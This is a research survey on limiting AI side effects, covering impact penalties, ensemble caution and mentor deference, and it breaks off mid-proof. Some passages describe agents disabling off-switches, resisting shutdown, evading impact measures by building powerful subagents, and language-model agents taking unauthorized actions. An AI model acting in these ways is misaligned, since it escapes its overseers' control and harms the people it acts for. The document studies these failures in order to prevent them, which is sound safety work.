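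## SafeLife: limiting change without knowing what things are

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's reward was right in the world where she tested it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that the method therefore can't prevent damage from a reward that was already wrong there. They worked on impact penalties, which don't require the agent to know what it is changing.

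Their example is a robot that has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. Its proxy reward counts only time, so the robot walks into the vase. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase, but it would also stop a robot from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A penalty is more flexible. At each step the robot receives

task reward − λ × (deviation of the present state from a baseline state)

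The baseline is a state of the world used for comparison, such as the room as the robot found it, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Walking round the vase takes only a little longer, so a modest penalty makes the detour worthwhile. The reward for making an omelette is large enough to outweigh the same penalty for breaking eggs.

### What a broken vase puts out of reach

A simple way to measure deviation is to check whether the robot can still get back to the baseline state. It can't after breaking either one vase or a hundred, so the penalty is the same, and once the robot has broken one vase it has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

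Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed *relative reachability*, which measures how many states the robot has lost. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is γ^N, where N is the number of steps the quickest route takes and γ is 1 or slightly less. If no route exists, it is 0. The deviation is

average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(present; s), 0)

In a small grid world used to test both measures, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box sideways, which leaves it movable, or take a shorter path that jams it in a corner permanently. Either push makes the starting state unreachable, so agents with the simple measure took the shorter path and jammed the box. Jamming the box makes far more states unreachable than pushing it sideways, so agents with relative reachability took the longer path.

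The measure still doesn't grow in proportion to the damage. Suppose a room holds ten vases, and γ is 1. Each vase can be intact or broken, which gives 1,024 arrangements, and a robot that can break vases but not mend them can reach all of them at first. Breaking one vase puts half the arrangements out of reach, a deviation of 0.5. Breaking all ten leaves only one arrangement reachable, a deviation of 0.999, so the last nine vases together add no more than the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, but the agent would then need to learn something about those values. They also note that the exact calculation is intractable in anything more complex than a grid world, because it covers every pair of states.

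### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of changes in state. In its method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the designer gives the agent auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The agent gets no reward for achieving them, but it loses reward when an action changes how well it could achieve them. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and probably with what the designer wanted. If she later corrects the reward, an agent that has preserved its ability to achieve other goals can still do what she intended.

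Let Q_i(s, a) be how much of auxiliary goal i the agent could achieve by taking action a in situation s and pursuing only goal i from then on. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. Then

PENALTY(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = sum over i of Q_i(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Dividing by SCALE keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues loosely describe λ as the designer's belief about how wrong her reward might be.

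The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent about to be shut down can do more if it disables the switch than if it does nothing, so disabling it counts as a gain.

Suppose a robot stands on a grid with a vase on the square ahead, the door just beyond it, and the robot's charger three squares behind. The robot has two auxiliary goals, to polish the vase and to reach the charger. Polishing takes one step from any square that touches the vase, even at a corner. Each goal is worth 0.9^n, where n is the number of steps the robot needs to achieve it, including the present one.

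| First step | Polish the vase | Reach the charger | PENALTY | PENALTY / SCALE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive into the vase | 0 | 0.590 | 0.876 | 0.60 |
| Step aside | 0.81 | 0.590 | 0.066 | 0.04 |

Stepping aside and driving into the vase both put the robot a little further from its charger, but driving into the vase also makes polishing it impossible.

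The penalty also applies at each later step. The route through the vase takes two moves with a total penalty of 0.70, and the route round it takes four moves with a total of 0.17. If reaching the door earns 1 point and every move costs 0.1, the routes score 0.8 − 0.70λ and 0.6 − 0.17λ. The robot breaks the vase if λ is below about 0.38, walks round it if λ is between 0.38 and 3.6, and stays where it is if λ is higher.

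Turner and colleagues tried the method in five small grid worlds, usually with 30 auxiliary goals that assigned a random reward to every state. In a box-pushing test like the one above, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from jamming the box. They take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together, since otherwise five random goals would rarely include one that discourages it. Reaching the agent's main goal ended the run and with it every auxiliary goal, so the penalty was λ and the net reward was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this was negative, and the agent never finished.

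### A world of fragile patterns

Each of those grid worlds had a few dozen states and one possible side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. Changing one cell can therefore cause changes that spread across a whole pattern.

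In SafeLife, an agent moves around such a grid, creating or destroying adjacent cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which earn nothing and often break when the agent comes near. The side-effect score compares where the green cells end up with where they would have been without the agent, and a perfect score is zero.

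Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents only on points. The damage these agents caused fell by 30 to 50% early in training, as they learned to concentrate on their task. After that they became more efficient but no safer. The researchers also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. The penalty worked poorly in levels with spawners, devices that keep producing new cells at random. The agent tended to destroy the spawners, because that kept the grid closer to its starting state.

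Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal, without telling the agent that green cells mattered. They first let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and collected pictures of the grid. They trained a neural network called a variational autoencoder to compress each picture into one number, which became the reward for the auxiliary goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from different situations. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it learned the real task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This version leaves out SCALE, so its values of λ aren't comparable with those above.

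The main comparison was with agents trained without a penalty using PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The researchers also trained agents with DQN, another standard algorithm, and with a "naive" penalty for cells that differed from their starting state.

| Task | AUP's reward against PPO's | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | Naive penalty against AUP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% | less reward, also few side effects |
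| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% | less reward, far fewer side effects |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% | less reward, fewer side effects |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

The naive penalty looks good in the first three tasks because nothing moves there unless the agent disturbs it, so the penalty measures nearly the same thing as the side-effect score. With spawners, the naive penalty was useless, but AUP had one of its best results. AUP also earned more reward than PPO in two tasks. Turner and colleagues suspect that AUP's penalty happened to guide learning, but they don't know why a random goal would do that.

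A fifth set of agents had a cruder auxiliary goal, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken picture. In the spawner task, this goal cut side effects by 48% and matched AUP's reward, but it achieved little in the other tasks. Almost any auxiliary goal may therefore help somewhat, but goals based on the compressed pictures seem to have been easier for the agent to learn.

These are good results for a method that is given no information about green cells, but the agent still does 63% of the usual damage. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same eight levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase when they trained agents on more levels. AUP still did less damage than PPO, even with its worst settings. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one, the opposite of what happened in the small grid worlds, and the researchers couldn't explain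 why. When they raised the final λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. The penalty also affects only what the agent eventually learns to do, so the agent can break any number of patterns while it is learning.

### Choosing the baseline

AUP compares each action with doing nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues used two conveyor belt examples to show how simpler comparisons fail.

The first belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a loss, even though the agent didn't cause it. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt. This is *interference*, and it could do much more harm if the agent tries to stop everyone else from changing anything.

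Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive but creates another. On the second belt, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase that was about to fall off the end. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counted as a deviation, and the agent was penalized for it at every step. It therefore collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Researchers call this *offsetting*. The one-step comparison avoids both problems because it counts each change once, when the agent makes it.

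However, some offsetting is useful. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. An agent that looks ahead is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. But once it is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

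Their solution again compares against the world in which the agent never acted, and rewards the agent for keeping future tasks possible. For each possible future goal, they compare the real agent with an imagined one that has done nothing so far. If the real agent would need n steps to reach the goal and the idle one would need m, the reward is the smaller of γ^n and γ^m. The real agent therefore gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway, such as the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in a world without chance, no policy can collect more of this extra reward than doing nothing does, so the reward gives the agent no reason to interfere.

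This baseline brings back the incentive to return the rescued vase to the belt. The proposed fix is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that this reward may be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects, and that it gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. They regard offsetting as unsolved and would like a baseline that separates the consequences of finishing the task, which the agent should leave alone, from things it disturbed along the way.

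Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that the one-step comparison would then not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, since a crash would spill it anyway. A better baseline would be to follow the road, but somebody who understands driving has to specify it, and it won't help a robot in a kitchen.

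### Harm that leaves the measured quantity unchanged

AUP protects a thing only if harming it changes what the agent could do. If a sleeping hedgehog replaces the vase and reaching the charger is the only auxiliary goal, the total penalty is 0.20 for driving over the hedgehog and 0.41 for going around it, because the detour takes more moves. Raising λ here makes the detour *less* attractive.

Random goals defined over every state would partly fix this, because a world with a dead hedgehog is a different state from one with a live hedgehog. The agent doesn't need a label for hedgehogs, but its sensors must detect the difference and its description of the world must include it.

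A capable agent might also deliberately evade the measurement. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* describes an agent that builds a second agent to act for it. The penalty depends on what the first agent could achieve, and in many circumstances building the second has little effect on that. An *Appendix* to the series explains how the second agent could then become very powerful without triggering the penalty.

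One reply is to make the agent's own task the auxiliary goal. If the second agent makes the task easier, the first agent becomes more able to achieve it and is penalized for the increase. This seems right, provided the first agent's estimates include everything the second could do for it. None of the experiments above tested this, since no agent in them could build another.

### Useful work needs some impact

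Some tasks consist almost entirely of changing things. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The system picks whichever reaction makes the product with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and the alternative gives off only oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one still allows toxic waste. The penalty would also discourage beneficial side effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

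AUP partly addresses this by letting the designer choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people care about. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to use the factory's equipment, and using those skills as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious job. The agent would then be careful about anything that affects those skills. Choosing such goals is easier than listing every possible accident, but the designer still has to know roughly what needs protecting.

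Even with good goals, someone has to set λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be so narrow that the designer misses it, going straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. In the example of the robot and the vase, if the way round led over a steep ramp that took away another 0.4 points, the robot would take it only when λ was between about 1.13 and 1.19. Lindner and colleagues also suggest having the agent ask the designer when the penalty is high, which seems more promising to me than any single value of λ.

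### Changing the room instead

People can also move the vase out of the agent's way. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) argue that impact penalties are hard to design because an agent's behaviour is very sensitive to the baseline and the measure of deviation. They add that users may not want to avoid every side effect. For example, someone may prefer a dirty rug if their robot would take ten times as long to push a box round it.

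In an alternative called *environment shaping*, the robot plans its task and shows a person some sample routes. The person estimates the damage and picks the modification, such as covering a rug, that prevents the most damage for its cost. The robot then plans again, and the person undoes any change that stops the robot from finishing the task or fails to reduce the damage.

Saisubramanian and colleagues simulated this on a 15 by 15 grid with a rug, a vase and 24 possible modifications. Dirtying the rug or knocking over the vase carried a penalty of 5, and moving the vase cost 1. After seeing at most five routes, the simulated person found a change that prevented the damage without affecting the robot's route. In a driving simulation with potholes, ten routes were enough if the person could consider every modification and the car could accept a route up to 25% more costly.

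Another robot in the box-pushing simulation learned from feedback, with a person disapproving of harmful actions, but it couldn't avoid the damage, partly because its description of the world left out the floor surface. Disapproval can't teach a robot to avoid rugs if it can't tell a rug from bare floor. Covering the rug still prevents the damage, because the person identifies the rug.

That is also why shaping does little to protect an entity nobody expected. A person can clear vases out of a corridor in advance, but can't do the same for hedgehogs that wander in later. The method suits a robot that repeats one task in a place its owner controls, and Saisubramanian and colleagues limit it to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

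### Penalties for language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the closest recent use of AUP with language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other models, called overseers. Each overseer scores a proposed action and a cautious baseline action, and the penalty is the sum of the differences between the two scores across all overseers. The agent picks the action with the highest value after subtracting λ times the penalty.

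They also showed how to set λ automatically. The designer chooses a target rate of violations, and λ goes up after a violation and down after a clean step. With a target of 15% and their step size of 0.1, one avoidable violation raises λ by 0.085, and a clean step lowers it by 0.015. They proved that the long-run rate stays at or below the target if the baseline action is always safe and the overseers can tell every other action apart from it.

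In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure while five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 watched for problems such as harm and dishonesty. Overman and Bayati ran the game ten times at each setting, with 100 steps per run.

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
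| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The first reduction had no clear effect on reward, since the difference between 54.0 and 55.5 is well within the variation between runs. The reduction to 6.2% lowered reward by about a quarter. In a separate coding test, the method also kept violations close to the chosen targets.

But this method falls far short of protecting things without identifying them. The overseers have to recognise what is harmful, and the baseline was the action with the fewest violations according to another set of model calls. The agent also becomes more careful only after doing something wrong, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

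Most other work measures the side effects of language-model agents without trying to reduce them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models took an unauthorized action, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% in the other tasks. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change, which a test that checks only for task success would miss.

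An impact penalty is poorly suited to ambiguous cases. If a user has two contacts called Anna, emailing the wrong one changes the world about as much as emailing the right one. The agent needs to ask which Anna the user meant, but training doesn't reliably teach it to. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of its trained variants learned to ask when a contact was ambiguous.

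## Learning to be cautious: shoes shown to an agent trained on digits

In one small experiment, an agent learned to ask about unfamiliar things, although nobody told it what was unfamiliar or which action was safe. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, gave their agent pictures of handwritten digits and eleven possible actions. Ten of these name a digit, and earn 1 point if the name is right and nothing if it is wrong. The eleventh always earns 0.25 points. The researchers call it asking for help, but the agent is given only the actions' numbers, and nobody answers.

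After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing, such as an ankle boot, or of letters. It gets no rewards for these pictures and can't learn from them, so the test measures how it behaves when it first sees something new. A boot isn't any of the ten digits, so the sensible choice is to ask for help, which always earns 0.25. Even an agent that mistook the boot for an unreadable digit should ask, because a random guess would earn only 0.1 on average.

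An ordinary agent trains one neural network to predict the reward for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. When shown clothing, such an agent asked for help less than 2% of the time. Its network was never trained on clothing, so its predictions for the ten digits are largely arbitrary. If any of them is above 0.25, the agent names a digit instead of asking for help.

### Two thousand networks and a boot

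Networks can fit the digits equally well and still make different predictions for a boot. Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore trained 2,000 networks, called an *ensemble*, on the same digits, starting each from different random weights and shuffling the pictures differently. Nearly all the networks predict 1 point for labeling a clear 7 as a 7, but their predictions for a boot vary more. This spread measures epistemic uncertainty and, unlike a class called "other", requires no examples of boots.

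The method also needs the networks' predictions of the reward for asking for help to agree, even on a picture of a boot. An earlier version of the paper, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), explains why they do. The last layer of each network predicts an action's reward by adding a constant to a weighted sum of the picture's features. Asking earned 0.25 on every training picture, so the features don't help predict that reward. Training usually keeps weights small, so the weights for asking shrink towards zero and the constant settles at 0.25, which becomes the prediction for any picture.

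The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls ensembles the de facto gold standard for measuring uncertainty in deep learning, because they have consistently beaten approximate Bayesian methods at calibration and at detecting unfamiliar inputs. It adds that their apparent advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

### One update by hand

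The agent still needs a way to turn disagreement into caution. Mohammedalamen and colleagues used *k-of-N* optimisation, which comes from Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*. Starting from a random policy, the agent repeats five steps:

1. Draw N networks from the ensemble.
2. Score the current policy using each network's predicted rewards.
3. Keep the k networks that give the lowest scores, and average their predictions.
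4. For each action, work out how much more it would earn than the current policy under that average. This difference is the action's *regret*. Add it to a running total.
5. Choose actions from now on with probabilities proportional to their totals, ignoring any that are negative.

Suppose the agent has only three actions, starts out choosing them equally often, and samples three networks for a picture of a boot.

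| Network | Name it "1" | Name it "7" | Ask | Score of the current policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

With k = 1, the agent keeps only network C. Under C, answering "1" earns 0.15 less than the current policy, answering "7" earns 0.05 more, and asking earns 0.10 more. The agent therefore stops answering "1". It answers "7" a third of the time and asks two-thirds of the time. With a larger k, the same update gives a different policy.

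| k | Averaged predictions for "1", "7" and asking | Policy after one update | Best policy against these networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00, 0.20, 0.25 | 33% "7", 67% ask | always ask |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.25 | 80% "1", 20% ask | always "1" |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.25 | always "1" | always "1" |

At k = 3 the agent plans on the average of all three networks, so their disagreement has no effect, as in Lavaland. At k = 1 it asks, because any other policy would earn less than 0.25 under network C.

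The most cautious agent in the experiment was 1-of-20, meaning k = 1 and N = 20. It ran for 100 rounds with 20 fresh networks each time, so the researchers needed 2,000 networks. The worst of 20 randomly drawn networks falls, on average, at about the 5th percentile of the whole ensemble. The agent therefore plans for a bad case, but not the worst one imaginable, and the designer chooses how bad by setting k and N. Chen and Bowling proposed this approach because planning for the worst case ignores how unlikely it is, while optimising for an exact percentile is computationally intractable in general.

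Policies with the same ratio of k to N can perform differently. In a simulation of a diabetic patient choosing insulin doses, Chen and Bowling found that a 10-of-50 policy did worse than a 1-of-5 policy in favourable cases but slightly better in the worst fifth of cases.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a simpler method, which lowers an action's score when an ensemble, or a group of simulated human annotators, disagrees about it. In the example above, subtracting one standard deviation from each average would cut the score for "1" from 0.5 to 0.13, so the agent would ask in this case too.

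### How often the agent asked

| Agent | Asked about clothing | Asked about letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | about 2% | about 1% |
| 1-of-20, one policy for all the pictures | 29% | 6% |
| 1-of-20, a separate plan for each picture | 89% | 68% |

The large gap between the last two rows comes from how the agent ranks networks. Suppose there are two pictures and two networks. Network A predicts that guessing earns 1 on the first picture and 0 on the second, and network B predicts the reverse. If the agent plans for both pictures together, guessing averages 0.5 under either network, which beats the 0.25 for asking, so it guesses. If it plans for one picture at a time, one of the networks predicts that guessing earns 0, so it asks. When one policy has to cover 10,000 pictures of clothing, a network that predicts a low reward for guessing on one boot often predicts a high reward on another,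 and averaging these predictions removes much of the caution.

The 89% figure is the relevant one for an agent deciding what to do about a single unfamiliar thing. But the agent has to run its rounds of planning after seeing it, which may be too slow for a car.

Caution did little harm to the agent's normal work. Every version classified between 96.9% and 99.4% of new digits correctly. The 1-of-20 agent, which planned for each picture separately, asked questions about 2.8% of digits and misread 0.3%, while an agent that planned on the average of its networks asked about almost none and misread 0.6%. The 1-of-20 agent therefore asked roughly ten questions for each misreading it avoided.

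These results depend on the reward for asking. When the researchers lowered it to 0.1, the cautious agents asked less often. When they raised it to 0.5, the agents asked about nearly every unfamiliar picture, and 1-of-20 also asked about 7.6% of the digits. The order of the agents from least to most cautious stayed the same. So although the agent works out when to ask, a designer still has to set the reward for asking.

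### Caution with no safe action to point to

A designer could get much the same result on this task by adding a detector for unfamiliar pictures and a rule to ask whenever it finds one. Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore made the task harder by removing the eleventh action. Naming the digit *a* earns *a* + 1 points if it is right and loses (*a* + 2)/9 if it is wrong. Naming a 0 gains 1 point or loses 0.22, and naming a 9 gains 10 points or loses 1.22. If all digits are equally common, naming any one of them blindly loses 0.1 points on average, so the choices differ only in how many points the agent can gain or lose.

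When shown clothing, the cautious agents chose lower digits than the ordinary agent, and the moderately cautious 5-of-10 agent fell in between. None of them had a rule linking low digits to safety. A detector alone would not help here, because it would flag a boot without determining what the agent should do about it.

In a third version, the agent could again ask for help, but help was available only some of the time, and a signal in the input showed when. Asking earned 0.05 if help was available and lost 1.22 if it wasn't, as much as the worst possible wrong answer. The cautious agents asked much more often than the others when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose low digits instead.

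Caution reduced accuracy much more here. Planning for each picture separately, the 1-of-20 agent named only 84% of ordinary digits correctly when help was available and 89% when it wasn't, compared with 99% for an agent that planned on averages. When help was available, it asked for help on 10% of digits. When it couldn't ask, all its failures were wrong answers. These presumably occurred because it often named a low digit to limit its losses on a picture that most of its networks could read.

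### Too little training leaves no caution

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tested whether the caution comes from learning. They returned to the first task, added a little random noise to the rewards, and trained the networks on 1%, 10% or 100% of the digits. With the noise, one example was no longer enough to show that asking always earns about 0.25.

With 1% of the data (600 pictures), planning against the worst networks produced no extra caution on clothing or letters. The networks hadn't learned that asking earns a small but reliable reward. In the boot example, if network C predicted 0.05 for asking instead of 0.25, naming a 7 would be the best action under C, and the same update would move the agent entirely to "7". An agent can choose a safe action when unsure only if its networks all predict that the action is safe, including in situations none of them was trained on. Some theoretical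 work, such as *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026), fixes the reward for abstaining at 0, but an agent that has to discover its own safe actions doesn't start out knowing that reward.

With 10% of the data, the caution returned and was stronger than with all of it. This is probably because 6,000 pictures are enough to teach the networks about asking, but let them disagree more about everything else. The 1-of-20 agent asked on 9% of ordinary digits after training on a tenth of the data and on 2.5% after training on all of it, which fits this explanation. More data can therefore make an agent less cautious about things it still hasn't seen.

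### Obstacles that move onto the road

The last test was a driving game on a small grid, with two lanes and a ditch on each side. The car earns 1 point for each space it moves forward, loses 2 points for each space it travels in a ditch, and loses points equal to twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. It can see two spaces ahead but can travel three per turn, so at top speed it can hit an obstacle it couldn't see when it chose its speed. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but they also appeared on the road in the test.

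Agents that planned with the average of their networks' outputs drove at full speed almost all the time. Training had given them clear evidence that driving fast on the road earns reward, but no evidence about hitting obstacles there. The more cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Some of the 2,000 networks had extended the penalty from the ditch to collisions on the road, assigning a loss of 6 points to a collision at top speed and 2 points to one at the lowest speed. The cautious agents therefore slowed down when uncertain, unlike Uber's car in Tempe.

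However, this problem is easier than the one in Tempe because the grid labels every obstacle, leaving the agent uncertain only about whether hitting one matters in a new place. The boot is closer to an unclassified entity than these obstacles are.

For tasks like this one, which have no fixed end, the researchers proved that the method approaches the best k-of-N policy. Let U be the largest possible reward or penalty, A the number of actions, T the number of rounds, and γ the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. With probability 1 − p, the best policy found falls short by at most

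2U√(A/T) / (1 − γ) + 4U√(2 ln(1/p)/T)

The driving game has five actions and γ = 0.99. With p = 0.05, the proof's limit is about 46U after the 100 rounds the researchers ran. Every policy's score lies between −U and U, so no two scores can differ by more than 2U, and the proof rules nothing out until about 52,000 rounds. The experiments are better evidence here, because the agents' scores levelled off quickly and varied little between runs.

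### What the method can't be uncertain about

*Learning to Be Cautious* opens with a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time. The paper's method could in principle handle the change in how the road looks, but not the slipping tyres. It assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action will do, as in the driving game, where the brakes always work, and is uncertain only about how good the result is.

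Planning is much harder if the agent doesn't know how the world responds to its actions. Everything that has happened so far is then evidence about those responses, so the best policy may depend on the whole history instead of just the present situation. Chen and Bowling's simulated patient has nine possible states, three possible doses and three meals a day. By their formulas, a policy has to cover 27 decision points if only the rewards are uncertain, and 6,813 if the patient's response to insulin is uncertain too. The second number grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

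Mohammedalamen and colleagues' method is also tabular, meaning it stores separate action probabilities for every situation, and it has to evaluate its policy exactly in each round. This is practical for a small grid but not for a real street.

Another limit comes from the ensemble. When the 1-of-20 agent failed to ask about a letter, the letter usually looked like a digit. The agent read nearly every O as a zero and about four-fifths of the S's as fives. Nobody could do much better with an O, but the same mistake can happen whenever something dangerous resembles something familiar. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that an ensemble does not explicitly compare inputs with its training data. It flags an unfamiliar input only if its members happen to respond to it differently.

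Members of an ensemble sometimes agree even on unfamiliar data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of networks that process data about linked items, and found that independently trained members made very similar predictions, even when the data changed and their errors grew. The risk may be greater when members share components. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studied three models that used the same frozen encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers. After a change in appearance, their disagreement rose by only 13%. If a shared encoder gives a hedgehog and a heap of leaves the same numbers, the rest of the ensemble can't distinguish them, however varied it is.

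### Watering plants the robot has never seen

A follow-up, *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025), applied the method to a larger environment, in which a simulated robot waters plants in a room but sees its rewards in only one half of it. When the room held only ordinary plants, the robot learned to water them properly in both halves. In a later test, the unmonitored half also contained cacti, which the robot should not water. The robot had never seen a cactus in the monitored half, and it watered the cacti about as often as the other plants.

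The researchers then put cacti in both halves, so that the robot could learn about them, and added new kinds of plant to the unmonitored half. An ordinary robot watered one of the new kinds about four times per run, more often than it watered familiar plants in the monitored half. The average varied widely between runs, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8. The robot receives each kind of plant as a three-digit code, and this plant's code was the exact opposite of a cactus's, so the robot apparently treated it as a "super-plant".

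A 1-of-10 policy, using an ensemble of 500 networks, watered the new plant about a fifth as often as before and the familiar plants somewhat more. Mohammedalamen and Bowling count this as cautious behaviour, and it would be if the new plant were a cactus. But their robot treats doing nothing as harmless, and if the new plant needs as much water as the familiar ones, leaving it dry could kill it.

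## Proofs about agents that defer to a mentor

A robot that has never seen a plant has no evidence about whether water or drought would kill one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the general version of this problem "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions and has tried neither. It can't tell which one leads to a state that gives 1 point at every step forever and which leads to a state that gives nothing forever.

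No learning method can avoid this problem. Suppose two worlds differ only in which action leads to Heaven. The agent has seen the same things in both before it acts, so it picks the first of the two actions with the same probability q in both. Over T steps it earns q(T − 1) on average in one world and (1 − q)(T − 1) in the other. These add up to T − 1, so in at least one world it earns no more than half of what the right choice would have earned, and nothing it learns afterwards helps. A safe third action with a reward of 0.25 wouldn't solve the problem either, because an agent that always takes it gets 0.75 less per step than it could have in Heaven.

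Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, either because somebody regularly resets it or because it can get from any state to any other. This assumption is reasonable for a video game but not for a car. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that measure, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, since all its remaining actions are equally bad.

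A mentor who knows what to do resolves the agent's uncertainty with one answer. But an agent that asks at every step is not useful, so the proofs have to cover both how well the agent performs and how often it asks.

### Planning for the worst of the likely worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that decides when to defer to a mentor. It starts with a very large set of *world models*. A world model takes everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action, and gives probabilities for the agent's next observation and reward. Unlike the agent trained on digits, this agent can therefore be uncertain about what its actions do. It gives each world model a weight, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

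A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, it takes the models in order of weight until their total weight exceeds β, and plans for the worst of them:

chosen policy = argmax over policies π of (min over the top models ν of V(π, ν))

V(π, ν) is the reward the agent can expect from now on if it follows π and ν is true. Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

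Suppose the lawnmower from the first section has three world models for the lump in the grass.

| World model | Weight | Value of mowing on | Value of going round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves | 90% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wet leaves that slow the mower | 7% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| A hedgehog, after which all reward stops | 3% | 0 | 0.6 |

With β = 0.95, the mower considers only the two leaf models, which together have 97% of the weight. Continuing to mow is worth at least 0.7 under both, so it mows. With β = 0.98, it must also consider the hedgehog model, so it goes around the object. β therefore gives a precise meaning to "plausible" in the definition of a conservative action.

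The agent also keeps a weighted set of models of its mentor. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world model and one mentor model at random by weight, and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. Suppose the cautious mower, with a worst-case value of 0.6, draws the "leaves" model and a mentor model that would keep mowing, for a reward of 0.8. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the mower defers with a probability of 10%. The agent always defers when its worst-case value is 0, which happens when every policy might be ruinous.

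### What Cohen and Hutter proved

Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Let E be any such event, μ the true world, and μ_E an imaginary twin of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and pays no reward after that. Then

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

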